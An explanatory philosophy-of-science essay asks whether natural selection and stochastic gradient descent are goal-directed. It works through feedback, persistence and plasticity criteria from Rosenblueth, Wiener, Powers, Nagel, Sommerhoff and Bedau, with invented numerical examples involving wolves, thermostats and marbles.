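# Is Natural Selection Goal-Directed? Feedback, Persistence and Plasticity as Tests of Selection and of Gradient Descent

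## What natural selection and gradient descent do, and what a goal could be for them

Natural selection is the process by which heritable traits that help organisms reproduce become more common in a population over generations. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) trains neural networks, the systems behind most current artificial intelligence, by changing the numbers inside a network a little at a time in directions that lower a measure of error. Both processes yield intricate products without anyone having to design them in advance. Philosophers of biology have long asked whether natural selection is itself goal-directed, and the same question arises for SGD.

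In that debate, a system or process is called "goal-directed" if it tends toward an end state in the way that some stated test specifies. The term does not imply a mind. From the 1940s on, philosophers and cyberneticians (scientists and engineers who studied control in machines and animals together) developed several such tests so that they could discuss a homing torpedo and a migrating bird in the same terms.

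Biology students learn early that evolution has no goal. Lumen Learning, a publisher of college course materials, tells them that evolution "is not goal directed" and that species "simply track their changing environment". The second phrase is in slight tension with the first, since a radar dish that tracks an aeroplane is the kind of machine that cyberneticians called goal-directed. Selection can also look like a search through possible organisms. Biologists often slip into saying that it "explores" options, and Gregory (2009), in *Understanding Natural Selection*, lists this habit among the things that mislead students. Some philosophers and biologists now argue that the textbooks are wrong and that evolution under selection is goal-directed.

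### Natural selection

The biologist Richard Lewontin reduced natural selection to three conditions: individuals in a population differ from one another, offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble other members of the population, and some variants leave more offspring than others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* starts from these conditions.

New variants come from mutations, which are copying errors in DNA, and from the reshuffling of genes in sexual reproduction. The chance of a given mutation does not depend on whether it would help. For instance, a few bacteria may already be resistant to an antibiotic before they are exposed to it, and they go on dividing while the rest die. Selection sorts the variants after they arise, and it has wide scope because many species produce far more offspring than survive to breed. An oyster may release as many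 as 114 million eggs in one spawning, yet in a population of steady size only two offspring per pair, on average, live to breed.

Darwin illustrated natural selection with a population of wolves in which the longer-legged animals run faster and catch more prey. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that 100 wolves out of 1,000 have long legs, that pups always inherit their parent's leg length, and that a long-legged wolf leaves on average 1.2 surviving pups while a short-legged one leaves 1.0. The next generation has 120 long-legged wolves and 900 short-legged ones, so the long-legged share has risen from 10% to 11.8%. One generation later it is 13.8%. It reaches about half after twelve generations and about 90% after twenty-four. The shares are the same if a food shortage keeps the total at 1,000, as long as it kills both types in equal proportion. The proportions change without any individual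 wolf's legs growing longer.

The figures 1.2 and 1.0 are the fitnesses of the two types, meaning the expected reproductive success of each type in a given environment. Fitness is an expectation because any particular long-legged wolf may fall through the ice before it breeds. It also depends on the environment; in dense forest, with prey that hides instead of running, the ranking might reverse. Fitness in this sense has little to do with physical fitness. Gregory points out that a trait can spread even if it shortens lives, as long as it raises the number of offspring.

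The arithmetic generalises easily. Write $p$ for the share of the long-legged type, $w_1$ for its fitness and $w_2$ for the fitness of the other type. The mean fitness of the population is $\bar{w} = p\,w_1 + (1-p)\,w_2$, and the share in the next generation is

$$p' = \frac{p\,w_1}{\bar{w}}.$$

A type's share of the population therefore grows exactly when its fitness is above the mean. In the wolf example, mean fitness rises from 1.02 to about 1.18 over twenty-four generations.

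Wolves actually carry two copies of each gene, and this can change the outcome. Let a gene come in two variants, $A$ and $a$, with shares $p$ and $q$. Write $w_D$ for the fitness of animals with two copies of $A$, $w_H$ for that of animals with one copy of each variant, and $w_R$ for that of animals with two copies of $a$. If the animals mate at random, a copy of $A$ has another $A$ as its partner with probability $p$ and an $a$ with probability $q$. Its average fitness is therefore $w_A = p\,w_D + q\,w_H$, and that of a copy of $a$ is $w_a = p\,w_H + q\,w_R$. The rule in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy then comes down to the same form as the one for the wolves:

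$$p' = \frac{p\,w_A}{p\,w_A + q\,w_a}.$$

If $w_D > w_H > w_R$, $A$ takes over the population. But if animals with one copy of each variant do best, neither variant takes over. With fitnesses of 0.9, 1 and 0.8, for example, the share of $A$ settles at two-thirds. Selection still acts in every generation, but the share no longer changes. Darwin knew of a case of this kind in plants whose flowers come in two or three forms that persist side by side, and he thought his theory explained why they persist. So it would be a mistake to identify selection with change in some direction, or to assume that any end it has must be one type taking over.

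Some writers use "natural selection" to mean only differences in reproduction, while others mean the whole cycle of variation, reproduction and inheritance, repeated over generations. The claim that selection pursues anything over time makes sense only for the whole cycle.

### Stochastic gradient descent

A neural network computes an output from an input, a label from a photograph for example, by a long series of simple arithmetical operations. The adjustable numbers in those operations are the network's weights, and a large network has billions of them. The loss is a number, computed from the network's outputs, that engineers set up training to lower; typically it is large when the outputs are far from the desired ones. The gradient is a list with one entry for each weight, which gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. SGD draws a random sample of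 the data, computes the gradient of the loss on that sample, and moves every weight a small step the opposite way:

$$w_{\text{new}} = w - \eta\, g,$$

where $g$ is the gradient and $\eta$ (eta) is a small number that sets the size of the step. Then it draws another sample and does the same again, often millions of times.

In a toy case, the network has a single weight $w$, which is also its output, and the data consist of two examples with targets 2 and 4. The loss on an example is the squared difference between output and target. Training starts at $w = 0$ with $\eta = 0.1$. If the first draw is the example with target 2, the gradient is $2(0-2) = -4$ and $w$ moves to 0.4. If the next draw is the example with target 4, the gradient is $-7.2$ and $w$ moves to 1.12. After many steps $w$ hovers around 3, where the average loss over the two examples is lowest, but it doesn't settle there. At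 $w = 3$, drawing the example with target 2 moves $w$ to 2.8, which lowers the loss on that example from 1 to 0.64 but raises the average over both from 1 to 1.04.

The seed is the number that determines the random choices in a training run, such as the initial weights and the order of the data. With a seed that put the second example first, the first two steps would have led to 1.04 instead of 1.12. This difference soon becomes negligible in the toy example, but it is much less obvious that it would in a network with billions of weights.

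Long-legged wolves were already in the population and left more pups, and nothing in the population pointed toward longer legs. SGD, by contrast, usually has only one set of weights at a time, and the computer works out the direction of each step from the loss.

### Product, process and designer

Arguments about goals in evolution or AI training often confuse three things: the product (an organism or a trained network), the process that made it, and, in some cases, a designer who set the process up. On most accounts of goals, a swallow that flies south has the goal of reaching a warmer place, but it does not follow that the selection that shaped swallows had any goal.

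In a lecture on cause and effect in biology, the evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr (1961) accepted that the behaviour of individual animals is purposive, but denied that natural selection is, or that any outside agency, "Nature" or God, had planned well-adapted organisms. Darwin had compared natural selection with the work of breeders, who decide which pigeons or cattle will reproduce. The comparison fails when it comes to purpose, because a pigeon breeder wants a certain kind of pigeon and nothing in the wild plays that role.

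SGD does have people in that position. Engineers choose the loss, the data and the step size for their own purposes, but those purposes do not settle whether the process is goal-directed. A gambler may shuffle a deck repeatedly in the hope that it will come out in order, but the shuffling does not tend toward that order. To tell whether natural selection or SGD is goal-directed, we have to look at how the process itself behaves.

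### Four candidate goals

The obvious candidate for SGD's goal is a low loss, while selection has at least four candidates, and what would count as reaching the goal is different for each.

1. Higher mean fitness. Selection reaches this goal when the population's average fitness is as high as the available variants allow (1.2, for the wolves).
2. A match between trait and environment. Selection reaches it when a trait has the form that does best in present conditions, such as legs of the right length for the local prey.
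3. Survival of the lineage. Selection meets this goal for as long as the line of descent has living members, so the goal is one to maintain and there is no moment of completion.
4. A particular trait. Selection reaches it when the population has the named trait, such as long legs, eyes or flight.

In the wolf example all four seem to advance together, which makes them easy to confuse, but one can advance while another does not. Suppose the deer that the wolves hunt give way to small animals that live in burrows. Long legs are now a burden, so short-legged wolves start to leave more pups. The match between legs and prey improves while the population moves away from long legs. If the deer vanish and nothing replaces them, the lineage ends, even though mean fitness rose in every generation until then.

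The third candidate is intuitively appealing, as McShea (2023) describes in *Evolutionary Success*. Selection involves competition, competition has winners, and the winners are those that survive and leave descendants, so the process might seem to come with its own standard of success. McShea defends elsewhere the view that large-scale evolution is goal-directed, but presents this argument only as how things might seem. This competition is between variants within a population, and a variant can win it in a lineage that is about to die out. Selection also cannot spread a trait because the trait will be useful later. As Gregory notes, adaptations are always to the conditions that earlier generations met.

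If the second candidate goal is a perfect match, selection almost never reaches it, because history, development and trade-offs between features all constrain adaptation. Darwin wrote to his friend Joseph Hooker that living things are "only perfect enough to struggle with their competitors". If the goal is instead the best match among the existing variants, selection may reach it often, but that is a much lower standard.

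To test whether evolution is goal-directed, one has to specify the system (a particular population in a particular valley, for example), the end state that is supposed to be its goal, and the disturbances it should be able to absorb. Water plankton that move up and down during the day show why the goal and the disturbances both matter. The philosopher Larry Wright argued that the goal of the movement is to keep the light around the plankton constant, and that experimenters can establish this by using artificial lights. The benefit of the movement is something else that varies with light. Wright thought it was a steady oxygen supply, while Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, thinks it is more likely the avoidance of predators. In ordinary sunlight, the light level and the benefit vary together, so observation alone can't show which one is the goal. Experimenters need a disturbance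 that changes one without the other. The same is true of the four candidate goals for selection, and an observation that fits all four is weak evidence for any one of them.

The range of disturbances matters just as much. Mayr reports trials by the ecologist Thomas Park in which two species of flour beetle shared a supply of flour until one displaced the other. At 34 °C and 70% humidity, *Tribolium castaneum* won all 30 trials. At 24 °C and 30% humidity, *Tribolium confusum* won all 20. At 29 °C and 70% humidity, *T. castaneum* won 55 trials and *T. confusum* won 11. These were contests between species, not selection within one, but they illustrate that whether such a process "always ends up" in a certain state depends on the range of conditions one allows.

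### The standard view

Most biologists since the middle of the twentieth century have held that organisms are goal-directed and that evolution is not. The biologist Colin Pittendrigh coined "teleonomy" in 1958 for the goal-directedness of living things, to separate the idea from older beliefs in purposes that guide nature as a whole. Mayr narrowed the term to systems that run on a program, such as the information in an animal's DNA. He argued that a warbler starting its migration acts purposefully because it has such a program, while evolution cannot act purposefully because it is a historical process without one. He added that research had found no evidence of "goal-seeking" by evolutionary lines. In Okasha's summary, Darwinism is incompatible with calling the process of evolution goal-directed, but not with calling its products goal-directed.

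How much this proves depends on the criterion. Gregory writes that selection cannot have "plans, goals, or intentions", which is surely right if only a mind can have a goal. But the tests of the cyberneticians and philosophers do not require a mind, and neither does Mayr's argument, which rests on the program. His argument gives an odd result for SGD, because a training run is a computer executing a program, and Mayr in 1961 counted a programmed computer as no less purposive than an animal acting on its genes. According to Okasha, Mayr later set a stricter standard: the program must have evolved, and the process must stop once it attains its end. Engineers write the program for SGD, and a run commonly stops after a set number of steps, whatever the weights are by then, so SGD fails this standard, as selection does.

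More generally, Okasha doubts that Mayr and the philosopher Ernest Nagel were entitled to assume they already knew which things are goal-directed. They disagreed about nearly everything else here, but both judged definitions by how well they fitted those supposedly known cases. If Okasha is right, we cannot use the intuition that evolution has no goal, or the intuition that it has one, to check a test of goal-directedness. Mayr dismissed a rival criterion, control by negative feedback, because he thought feedback merely makes a goal-directed process more accurate. By that criterion, selection's lack of a program would not show that it has no goal.

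## Purpose as control by negative feedback

*Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943), a paper by a physiologist, a mathematician and an engineer, proposed the feedback criterion that Mayr dismissed. In *The Birth of Cybernetics*, Pickering traces the paper to wartime work on an anti-aircraft predictor, which Wiener and Bigelow tried to build to forecast where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The device was not a success, but it led Wiener to describe purposeful behaviour as action that reduces the difference between the current state and an intended one. Engineers already used this principle in steam-engine governors and household thermostats. The paper's new claim was that the same analysis applies to machines, animals and people.

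To make that claim, Rosenblueth and colleagues deliberately ignored the inner structure of objects and considered only their outputs and inputs. An object's output is any change it produces in its surroundings, and its input is any outside event that modifies it. A torpedo and a cat have almost nothing in common inside, so a definition that mentioned nerves or batteries would have excluded one or the other.

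### The classification of 1943

Rosenblueth and colleagues call any change of an entity with respect to its surroundings "behaviour". A falling rock and a rusting gate both behave in this sense. They admit that the word is too broad to be useful, so they narrow it in four steps.

The first step is to separate active behaviour from passive behaviour. Behaviour is active if the object itself supplies the energy of its response, perhaps from a store that it filled earlier. Otherwise it is passive. A thrown ball is passive. A soaring bird is also passive, because the energy the bird uses stays in the air around it.

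Active behaviour is then either purposeful or random. It is purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal", where a goal is a final condition in which the object reaches a definite correlation, in time or space, with another object or event. Most of the examples are machines, because some people had held that all machines are purposeful, which Rosenblueth and colleagues thought was clearly wrong. A roulette wheel is designed to have no preferred result. A clock is designed for a purpose, but its hands don't move toward any final condition. A gun may serve a purpose, but its owner can also fire it at random, so hitting a target is not intrinsic to how it works. A torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism is purposeful, because it steers itself toward the ship.

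The third step separates purposeful behaviour with feedback from purposeful behaviour without it. When a snake strikes at a frog, the strike is probably over before nerve impulses can travel from the eye to the brain and on to the muscles, so the snake can't correct its aim on the way. Similarly, an engineer can set a machine to run into a lamp even though the machine is insensitive to light. The torpedo, by contrast, receives signals from the ship the whole way and changes course in response. Rosenblueth and colleagues reserve the word "teleological" for purposeful behaviour with feedback.

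They are not quite consistent about this, because they also write that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback, which would leave no class for the snake's strike. Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, suggests that "feedback" has two senses here. A signal from the frog starts the strike, but signals keep adjusting the movement after it has begun only in the teleological cases.

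The last step separates feedback that involves prediction from feedback that doesn't. An amoeba follows the source it reacts to, and there is no evidence that it anticipates where a moving source will go. A cat runs toward where the mouse is about to be. Rosenblueth and colleagues call this first-order prediction, because the cat has to foresee one path. Throwing a stone at a moving target is second-order, because the thrower must foresee the paths of both the target and the stone. They thought higher orders might be beyond rats and dogs. Behaviour can count as teleological without prediction, as the amoeba's does, so the familiar remark that evolution cannot look ahead does not by itself show that selection fails the feedback test.

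The test therefore has four parts: there is a goal; signals from the goal reach the object while it is acting; there is an error, which is the difference between the object's current state and the final state taken as its purpose; and the error controls what the object does next so as to reduce the error. Rosenblueth and colleagues saw this as a way to keep the idea of purpose without the older notion of a final cause, in which a later event brings about an earlier one. The torpedo's rudder turns because of the present error, which is an ordinary physical fact, and not because of the eventual collision with the ship.

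### Numbers for a thermostat, and what goes wrong with them

Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a thermostat controls a unit that can both heat and cool a room. Its reference state, the state against which it measures the error, is 20 °C. Every ten minutes it takes the room's temperature $T$ and changes that temperature by some multiple $k$ of the error:

$$T_{\text{new}} = T + k\,(20 - T).$$

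Let $k = 0.5$ and let the room start at 16 °C. The error is 4 degrees, so the unit adds 2 and the room reaches 18. The error is now 2, so the unit adds 1 and the room reaches 19, then 19.5 and so on. Now somebody opens a window, which cools the room by 1 degree every ten minutes. From 20 °C the temperature goes to 19, then 18.5, then 18.25, and it settles at 18, where the error is 2 degrees and the unit adds the 1 degree that the window removes. The thermostat does not get the room back to 20 °C, but without it the temperature would have kept falling.

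Feedback is negative when the correction opposes the error, as it does here. It is positive when part of the output returns with the same sign as the original signal and adds to it, as in some electrical amplifiers. Wiring the thermostat backwards would in effect make $k$ negative. With $k = -0.5$, a room at 16 °C would cool to 14, then 11, then 6.5 °C.

A thermostat can also fail even when it is wired correctly. Subtracting both sides of the rule from 20 shows that each new error is $(1-k)$ times the old one. If $k$ is between 0 and 1, the error shrinks smoothly. If $k$ is 1.5, the temperatures are 16, 22, 19, 20.5 and 19.75, so the room overshoots by less each time. If $k$ is 2.5, the temperatures are 16, 26, 11, 33.5 and −0.25. The swings grow because each correction, though in the right direction, is much too large.

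Rosenblueth and colleagues describe the same failure in a machine that chases a moving light. If the light turns and the machine overshoots badly, it receives an even stronger stimulus to turn back, overshoots again, and misses the light in widening swings. They trace this to poor damping, which makes the feedback positive at certain frequencies. A correction that arrives half a swing late pushes the machine further in the direction it is already going.

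They noticed that some patients overshoot like a badly damped machine. People with damage to the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain, may show nothing unusual at rest. But if a doctor asks such a patient to carry a glass of water from a table to the mouth, the hand swings more and more widely as the glass approaches, and the water spills. Nahas recounts that Wiener asked Rosenblueth whether any illness had this effect, and Rosenblueth at once named purpose tremor. The three then proposed that the main function of the cerebellum is to control the feedback in purposeful movement. So the analogy produced a hypothesis that physiologists could test, not just a new way of talking about purposes.

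The patient plainly still wants to drink, so an observer who recorded only the growing distance of the hand from its proper path would be wrong to conclude that the movement had no goal. Failure to reach a goal is therefore weak evidence that there was none. The test is whether the error controls the movement, and a badly tuned system can pass this test even while the error grows.

### Whose interpretation?

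The weak point of the classification is the phrase "may be interpreted". Rosenblueth and colleagues concede that their definition of purposeful behaviour is "relatively vague, and hence operationally largely meaningless", but they keep it because they think voluntary action gives the idea of purpose a firm basis. They argue that when we decide to drink, we select the purpose, not the contraction of particular muscles, and the rest follows automatically. They call this a physiological fact rather than a matter of interpretation. But it is a fact about creatures that act voluntarily, so it doesn't help us decide whether a torpedo's behaviour is purposeful.

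The philosopher Richard Taylor criticised the paper on this and other points, and *Philosophy of Science* printed his criticism, a reply by Rosenblueth and Wiener, and his rejoinder in a single 1950 issue. Some of his complaints are about wording. In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, Taylor (1950) notes that a perfectly still object would exhibit "behaviour" if the things around it moved, and that the word "correlation", on which the definition of a goal depends, is itself undefined. The first complaint is minor, because a still object that supplies no energy is excluded at the first step.

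His more serious objection was that we cannot identify the goal of an inanimate process without tacitly bringing in human purposes. Without them, any state in which a process happens to end could count as its goal, including the ditch where a boulder stops after rolling down a hill.

Rosenblueth and Wiener replied in *Purposeful and Non-purposeful Behavior* that Taylor seemed to "emphatically object" to nearly everything in their paper, if not all of it, and complained that he had offered no conception of purpose of his own. They also changed their classification, and according to Nahas they now allowed passive behaviour to be purposeful, with a compass needle and a weighted roulette wheel as examples. Taylor granted in his rejoinder that the reply removed some of the difficulties, and he supplied a conception of purpose based on belief and desire. He meant "belief" broadly enough that a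 man whose chair collapses under him believed it would hold, even if he never thought about it.

The change makes Taylor's objection harder to answer. The Earth's magnetic field turns a compass needle toward north, and within a quarter-turn it pulls harder the further the needle points away. This resembles error correction, although the needle supplies no energy and has nothing that measures the angle. If we also dropped the requirement of active behaviour from the feedback test, the needle would come close to passing. It seems better to keep the requirement there, although this leaves some doubt about whether the soaring bird passes, since it steers with its eyes but gets its lift from the air.

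We can call the ditch the boulder's goal, but the boulder's distance from the ditch does not control how it rolls. If the ditch were moved a few metres to the left, the boulder would roll as before, whereas a torpedo will follow a ship that changes course. So the feedback requirement removes most of the freedom that the phrase "may be interpreted" allows. Taylor thinks that purposes need beliefs and desires, and Nahas that a goal must belong to an agent. On either view a torpedo has no purpose of its own, even though it passes the feedback test. But this is no objection to the test if we want it only to pick out systems that steer by their errors, whatever we call them.

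### Is feedback essential?

Mayr objected that feedback only improves the precision of a goal-directed process. Okasha reports that Mayr thought the essential feature was a mechanism that initiates the process. The snake's strike supports Mayr here, because it seems directed at the frog if anything is, and no feedback guides it once it has begun.

The torpedo example supports the other side. A torpedo travelling at 20 metres per second needs 200 seconds to cover the 4 kilometres to a ship, and in that time a ship moving at 10 metres per second can travel 2 kilometres in any direction. If the ship turned, a torpedo that could not receive signals on the way would miss. Feedback here makes the difference between usually reaching the goal and usually not reaching it, which is more than added "precision". Feedback is probably one way of being goal-directed, and behaviour like the snake's is another.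 If so, passing the feedback test is good evidence that a process is goal-directed, but failing it is much weaker evidence that the process is not.

### Where the reference is

A torpedo can follow the noise of a ship, but a thermostat receives no signal from its goal, such as a temperature of 20 °C. The only signal it receives from the room is the present temperature, which it compares with the setting on its dial. The definition of a goal as a correlation with another object or event therefore fits the torpedo much better than the thermostat.

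The control theorist William Powers made this the centre of his account. Powers (1978), in *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems*, complains that a diagram in Wiener's *Cybernetics* misled a generation of life scientists. In the diagram, the difference between an "input" and the feedback drives the system's output. Psychologists took the "input" to be a sensory stimulus, but Powers points out that it is the reference signal, which indicates the desired value. Engineers draw it as an arrow from outside because a person sets it on an artificial system. In an organism, internal processes set it, and nobody outside can reach it directly. Powers thinks that "purpose" is another name for this inner signal.

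He illustrates the difference with a common experiment in which a person works a control to keep a cursor next to a mark on a screen. The experimenter calls any distance between the two an error. But the person could just as easily keep the cursor a fixed distance to one side, as a pilot who wants to lose altitude may hold the artificial horizon above its centre mark. By the pilot's own reference, there is no error. An experimenter who dislikes the result can only stop and persuade the person to adopt a different reference.

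Powers also insists that control systems control what they sense, not what they do. He writes the sensed quantity as the sum of two contributions,

$$q_i = g(q_o) + h(q_d),$$

where $q_o$ is the system's output, $q_d$ stands for all outside disturbances, and the functions $g$ and $h$ describe how each affects what the system senses. For the thermostat, $q_i$ is the temperature at the sensor, $q_o$ is the heat from the unit and $q_d$ includes the open window. If $g$ is zero, the system's actions make no difference to what it senses and there is no feedback. When $q_d$ changes, the output varies so as to cancel most of the effect on $q_i$. If you hold a candle under the sensor, the thermostat will keep the sensor near 20 °C and let the room freeze.

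A general test requires only that something in the system embodies the reference and affects what the system does. A thermostat meets this condition because its dial is part of the device, even though a householder turns it. Powers's account of organisms also requires the system's own processes to set the reference, but that would exclude the thermostat, one of the clearest cases of negative feedback. A reference that exists only in an observer's notes is not enough, even if the process happens to move toward it.

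### The checklist

A process passes the feedback test if it meets all of these conditions.

1. There is a definite system, and an observer can detect changes in it from outside.
2. The system supplies the energy for its own response. A compass needle does not.
3. There is a reference state, which one can specify without waiting to see where the process ends, and something in the system embodies it. A clock has no such final state.
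4. While the system is acting, it receives signals that depend on its present state, and its own actions change those signals. The snake's strike fails here.
5. The difference between the present state and the reference state drives the response. A different error, other things being equal, produces a different response.
6. The response opposes the error. If it fails to reduce the error, the reason is a fault such as delay or excessive correction, as in the cerebellar patient.

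The third condition is the hardest to check in a process that nobody built. We can test a thermostat by setting its dial to 22 °C and seeing whether the room reaches that temperature. Without a dial, we have to disturb the process and see which state, if any, it acts to restore. In Powers's terms, we can observe a natural reference only indirectly, as the input state that a system prefers.

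## Persistence and plasticity as marks of goal-directedness

Natural selection has no dial that shows its reference state. From the 1940s on, several biologists and philosophers defined goal-directedness almost entirely by behaviour. They asked whether a system keeps heading for the same end state when something interferes with it, and whether it can get there in more than one way.

### The two marks

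A system is persistent with respect to an end state if, within limits, it makes up for disturbances and so stays on a course toward that state or returns to one. A system is plastic with respect to an end state if it can reach the state from different starting points or by different routes. (Biologists also use "plasticity" for the way an organism can develop differently in different environments, and machine-learning researchers use it for a network's ability to keep learning. Neither sense matters here.)

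Tugby (2024) explains in *The property of goal-directedness* that a falcon has both marks. Its behaviour is plastic because it makes its way toward prey wherever in a field it starts. Its behaviour is also persistent because it changes its flight if the prey runs or an obstacle is in the way. Tugby defines a disturbance as something that would keep the system from the end state if the system made no compensating change. On this definition, a falcon that flies straight through a light breeze has not shown persistence, because the breeze would not have kept it from its prey.

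The marine biologist E. S. Russell described persistence and the use of alternative means in a 1945 book, one chapter of which is now available as *Goal-Directed Activity in Life*. Ernest Nagel later gave the two marks their best-known statement. His main example was the water content of mammalian blood, which stays at about 90%. *Goal-directed systems and the good* (Bedau 1992) gives a simplified version, in which the kidneys take water out of the blood and the muscles release water into it. When the animal drinks or sweats, both rates change in ways that bring the water content back toward 90%.

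Nagel called his account the system-property view because it bases goal-directedness on how a system is organised and behaves, not on intentions or programs. He used persistence and plasticity to argue against Mayr, who had tied goal-directedness to a program. According to Suppes (2012), in *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures*, Nagel's counterexample was the knee-jerk reflex. A program in the nervous system controls the reflex, but the reflex is not persistent. If a doctor holds the patient's shin still, the reflex doesn't raise the leg in some other way.

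### Three formal definitions

Gerd Sommerhoff, in *Analytical Biology* (1950), defined a relation that he called directive correlation. It has four parts: a prior cause $C$, an environmental variable $E$, a response variable $R$, and a goal $G$ that comes later. The prior cause affects both the environment and the response, so we can write $E = e(C)$ and $R = r(C)$. The goal comes about only when response and environment match, which we can write as $R = f(E)$. The response is directively correlated with the environment, with respect to $G$, if

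$$r(c) = f(e(c)) \quad \text{for every value } c \text{ in some range.}$$

An invented example is a goalkeeper facing a penalty kick, where $C$ is the swing of the striker's leg, $E$ is where the ball goes, $R$ is where the keeper dives, and $G$ is a save. One keeper reads the leg correctly and dives left for a kick to the left and right for a kick to the right. Another keeper always dives left. When the ball goes left, both make the same dive and the same save, but only the first keeper's dive is directively correlated with the ball, because only the first keeper would have dived right if the striker had kicked right.

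Sommerhoff's definition doesn't require feedback, so it covers the cases of aiming that the feedback test leaves out. A goalkeeper in mid-air can hardly correct the dive, and a snake can't correct its strike, yet both can be directively correlated with their targets.

In *The Structure of Science* (1961), Nagel treats the state of a system as made up of the states of its parts. Suppose the system is in its goal state $G$. A primary variation is a change in one part that would take the system out of $G$ if the other parts stayed the same. The system is "directively organised" if, after a primary variation, its parts change so that the system returns to $G$ or at least heads back towards it. Tugby notes in *Teleology* (2024) that we can treat a change in the environment the same way by giving the environment its own variable.

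Let $A$ be the rate at which the kidneys remove water from the blood, $B$ the rate at which the muscles release water into it, and $F$ the net rate at which drinking and sweating add it. Suppose that, in invented units per hour, $A = 3$, $B = 2$ and $F = 1$. Then $B + F - A = 0$ and the water content is steady. If the animal drinks so that $F$ rises to 4, water builds up at 3 units an hour. The kidneys could stop the build-up alone by going to $A = 6$, or the muscles could stop releasing water while the kidneys went to $A = 4$. In either case, the kidneys would have to work a little harder for a while to remove the surplus already collected. The response is persistent because it counters the drink, and plastic because more than one combination of rates will do so.

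R. B. Braithwaite emphasised plasticity in *Scientific Explanation* (1953). He defined a system's variancy as the collection of all sets of surrounding conditions, or "field conditions", under which a chain of events would lead from the system's present state to its goal. If the variancy contains only one set of conditions, the system reaches its goal by luck, and the more sets it contains, the more plastic the behaviour is. This brings plasticity close to persistence, since "starting from different conditions" now includes differences in the wind, the obstacles and the movements of the prey.

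### The marble in the bowl

If you put a marble anywhere inside a bowl, it comes to rest at the bottom, and if you push it up the side, it comes back. So the marble is plastic and persistent with respect to the bottom of the bowl, but hardly anyone would say it is directed at a goal. The same is true of a pendulum that a gust of wind sets swinging. Bedau calls the task of excluding such cases the equilibrium problem.

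The resemblance to a real control system can be exact. Suppose the bowl is shallow and full of thick syrup, so that the marble's speed is proportional to its distance $x$ from the bottom. Over equal intervals of time the marble then follows the rule

$$x_{\text{new}} = x + k\,(0 - x).$$

This is the same rule as the thermostat's, with the bottom of the bowl in place of 20 °C. If $k = 0.5$, a marble that starts 4 cm out will be 2 cm out, then 1 cm, then 0.5 cm, the same numbers as the thermostat's errors in degrees. Nobody could tell from the numbers alone which set came from the thermostat.

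Nagel refused to accept that marbles and pendulums are goal-directed, because the term would then apply to "well nigh all processes" and would no longer distinguish some from others. Bedau adds that a defective system would have the wrong goal. For example, a faulty thermostat that holds a room at 12 °C is persistent and plastic with respect to 12 °C. This second argument is weaker, because one might well say that the faulty thermostat does have 12 °C as its goal, although its owner wants something else. Tugby notes that Rosenblueth and Wiener allowed for a similar mismatch when they pointed out that a weapon could turn out to pursue victims its designer never intended.

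Another proposal is that a persistent and plastic system is goal-directed only if people are interested in its end state. Bedau rejects this too. There are presumably organisms that nobody will ever discover, and they still have goals. A person could also care very much whether a marble gets to the bottom of a bowl without this giving the marble a goal.

### Must the variables be independent?

Nagel's own solution, which he took from Sommerhoff, was to also require that the variables controlling a goal-directed system be independent. Within limits, any value of one at a given moment must be compatible with any value of the others at that moment. His example was the Watt governor, a pair of spinning arms that spread as a steam engine speeds up and so reduce the flow of steam. When the governor is not connected to the engine, any engine speed is compatible with any spread of the arms. The marble's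 position on the side of the bowl, by contrast, already fixes the force that pulls it back.

Bedau points out that the condition doesn't specify which variables have to be independent. He tries several answers and finds a counterexample to each.

Suppose we require that at least two independent variables, of any kind, govern a goal-directed system. This excludes an ideal pendulum. But a pendulum whose bob hangs from a rubber band meets the condition, because the band's length changes with air temperature, which is independent of gravity. So does a pendulum hung from a balloon, because gravity weakens slightly as the balloon rises and air pressure controls its height. Neither seems any more goal-directed than the ideal pendulum. Most real pendulums also meet the condition, since things like air resistance vary too.

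Temperature and air pressure don't push the bob back to the middle, so perhaps there must be two independent *restoring* forces, as there are with the kidneys and the muscles. Bedau replies with a magnetic pendulum, which has a steel bob and a magnet underneath. Gravity and magnetism both restore the bob, independently of each other. Requiring the restoring forces to work in coordination as well would exclude the magnetic pendulum, but it would also exclude the blood, because the kidneys and the muscles each respond directly to the water content and not to each other.

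Nagel may instead have meant that whatever pushes the system away must be independent of whatever brings it back. But a good control system makes the two dependent. When the weather gets colder, a working thermostat supplies more heat. So this condition excludes both the marble and the thermostat.

In the 1977 Dewey Lectures, after the philosopher Andrew Woodfield had criticised his earlier position, Nagel amended the condition to require that the two variables be independent except for the balance the system itself brings about. No law of nature alone links the governor's arms to the engine's speed. The link exists only because somebody built it. Bedau replies that if the bowl is broken, the marble no longer returns to a fixed point, so the balance between push and return depended on the bowl's structure, much as the engine's balance depended on the governor. This seems right, because gravity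 gives the marble its weight, but the bowl's shape turns that weight into a force toward the middle.

Another oddity of the amended condition, which Nagel accepted, is that a discovery in physics could change which systems count as goal-directed, because he defined independence relative to the *known* laws of nature. Suppes regards this as an honest admission about the state of science. Nagel had written in 1961 that people once took falling bodies and rising smoke to be goal-directed and later reclassified them, and he left open whether the distinction always has an objective basis.

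The last proposal Bedau considers is the philosopher Robert Van Gulick's suggestion that the causal link between disturbance and response must not be "simple and direct". Bedau replies with the example of a pendulum whose steel bob hangs from a rubber band above an electromagnet. A distant waterfall powers the electromagnet, and a device makes the temperature depend on the traffic on the Golden Gate Bridge. These links are very indirect, but the pendulum is still not goal-directed.

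Bedau's examples are hard to answer one by one, but they don't show that every condition on a system's organisation must fail. Tugby observes that pendulums and balls in bowls are not negative feedback mechanisms, so a feedback requirement excludes them. But it also excludes the snake and the goalkeeper. Bedau says in a note that his conclusions carry over to accounts based on feedback, though he doesn't work through any feedback example in the paper. His examples also rely on our being sure that a pendulum has no goal, and Okasha questions that sort of certainty.

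### Bedau's answer: value

Bedau concluded that the marble's behavior is not goal-directed because it lacks value. A woodpecker's search for grubs is good for the woodpecker, and a governor on a steam engine is good for the people who use the engine, but a marble rolling to the bottom of a bowl need not benefit anything.

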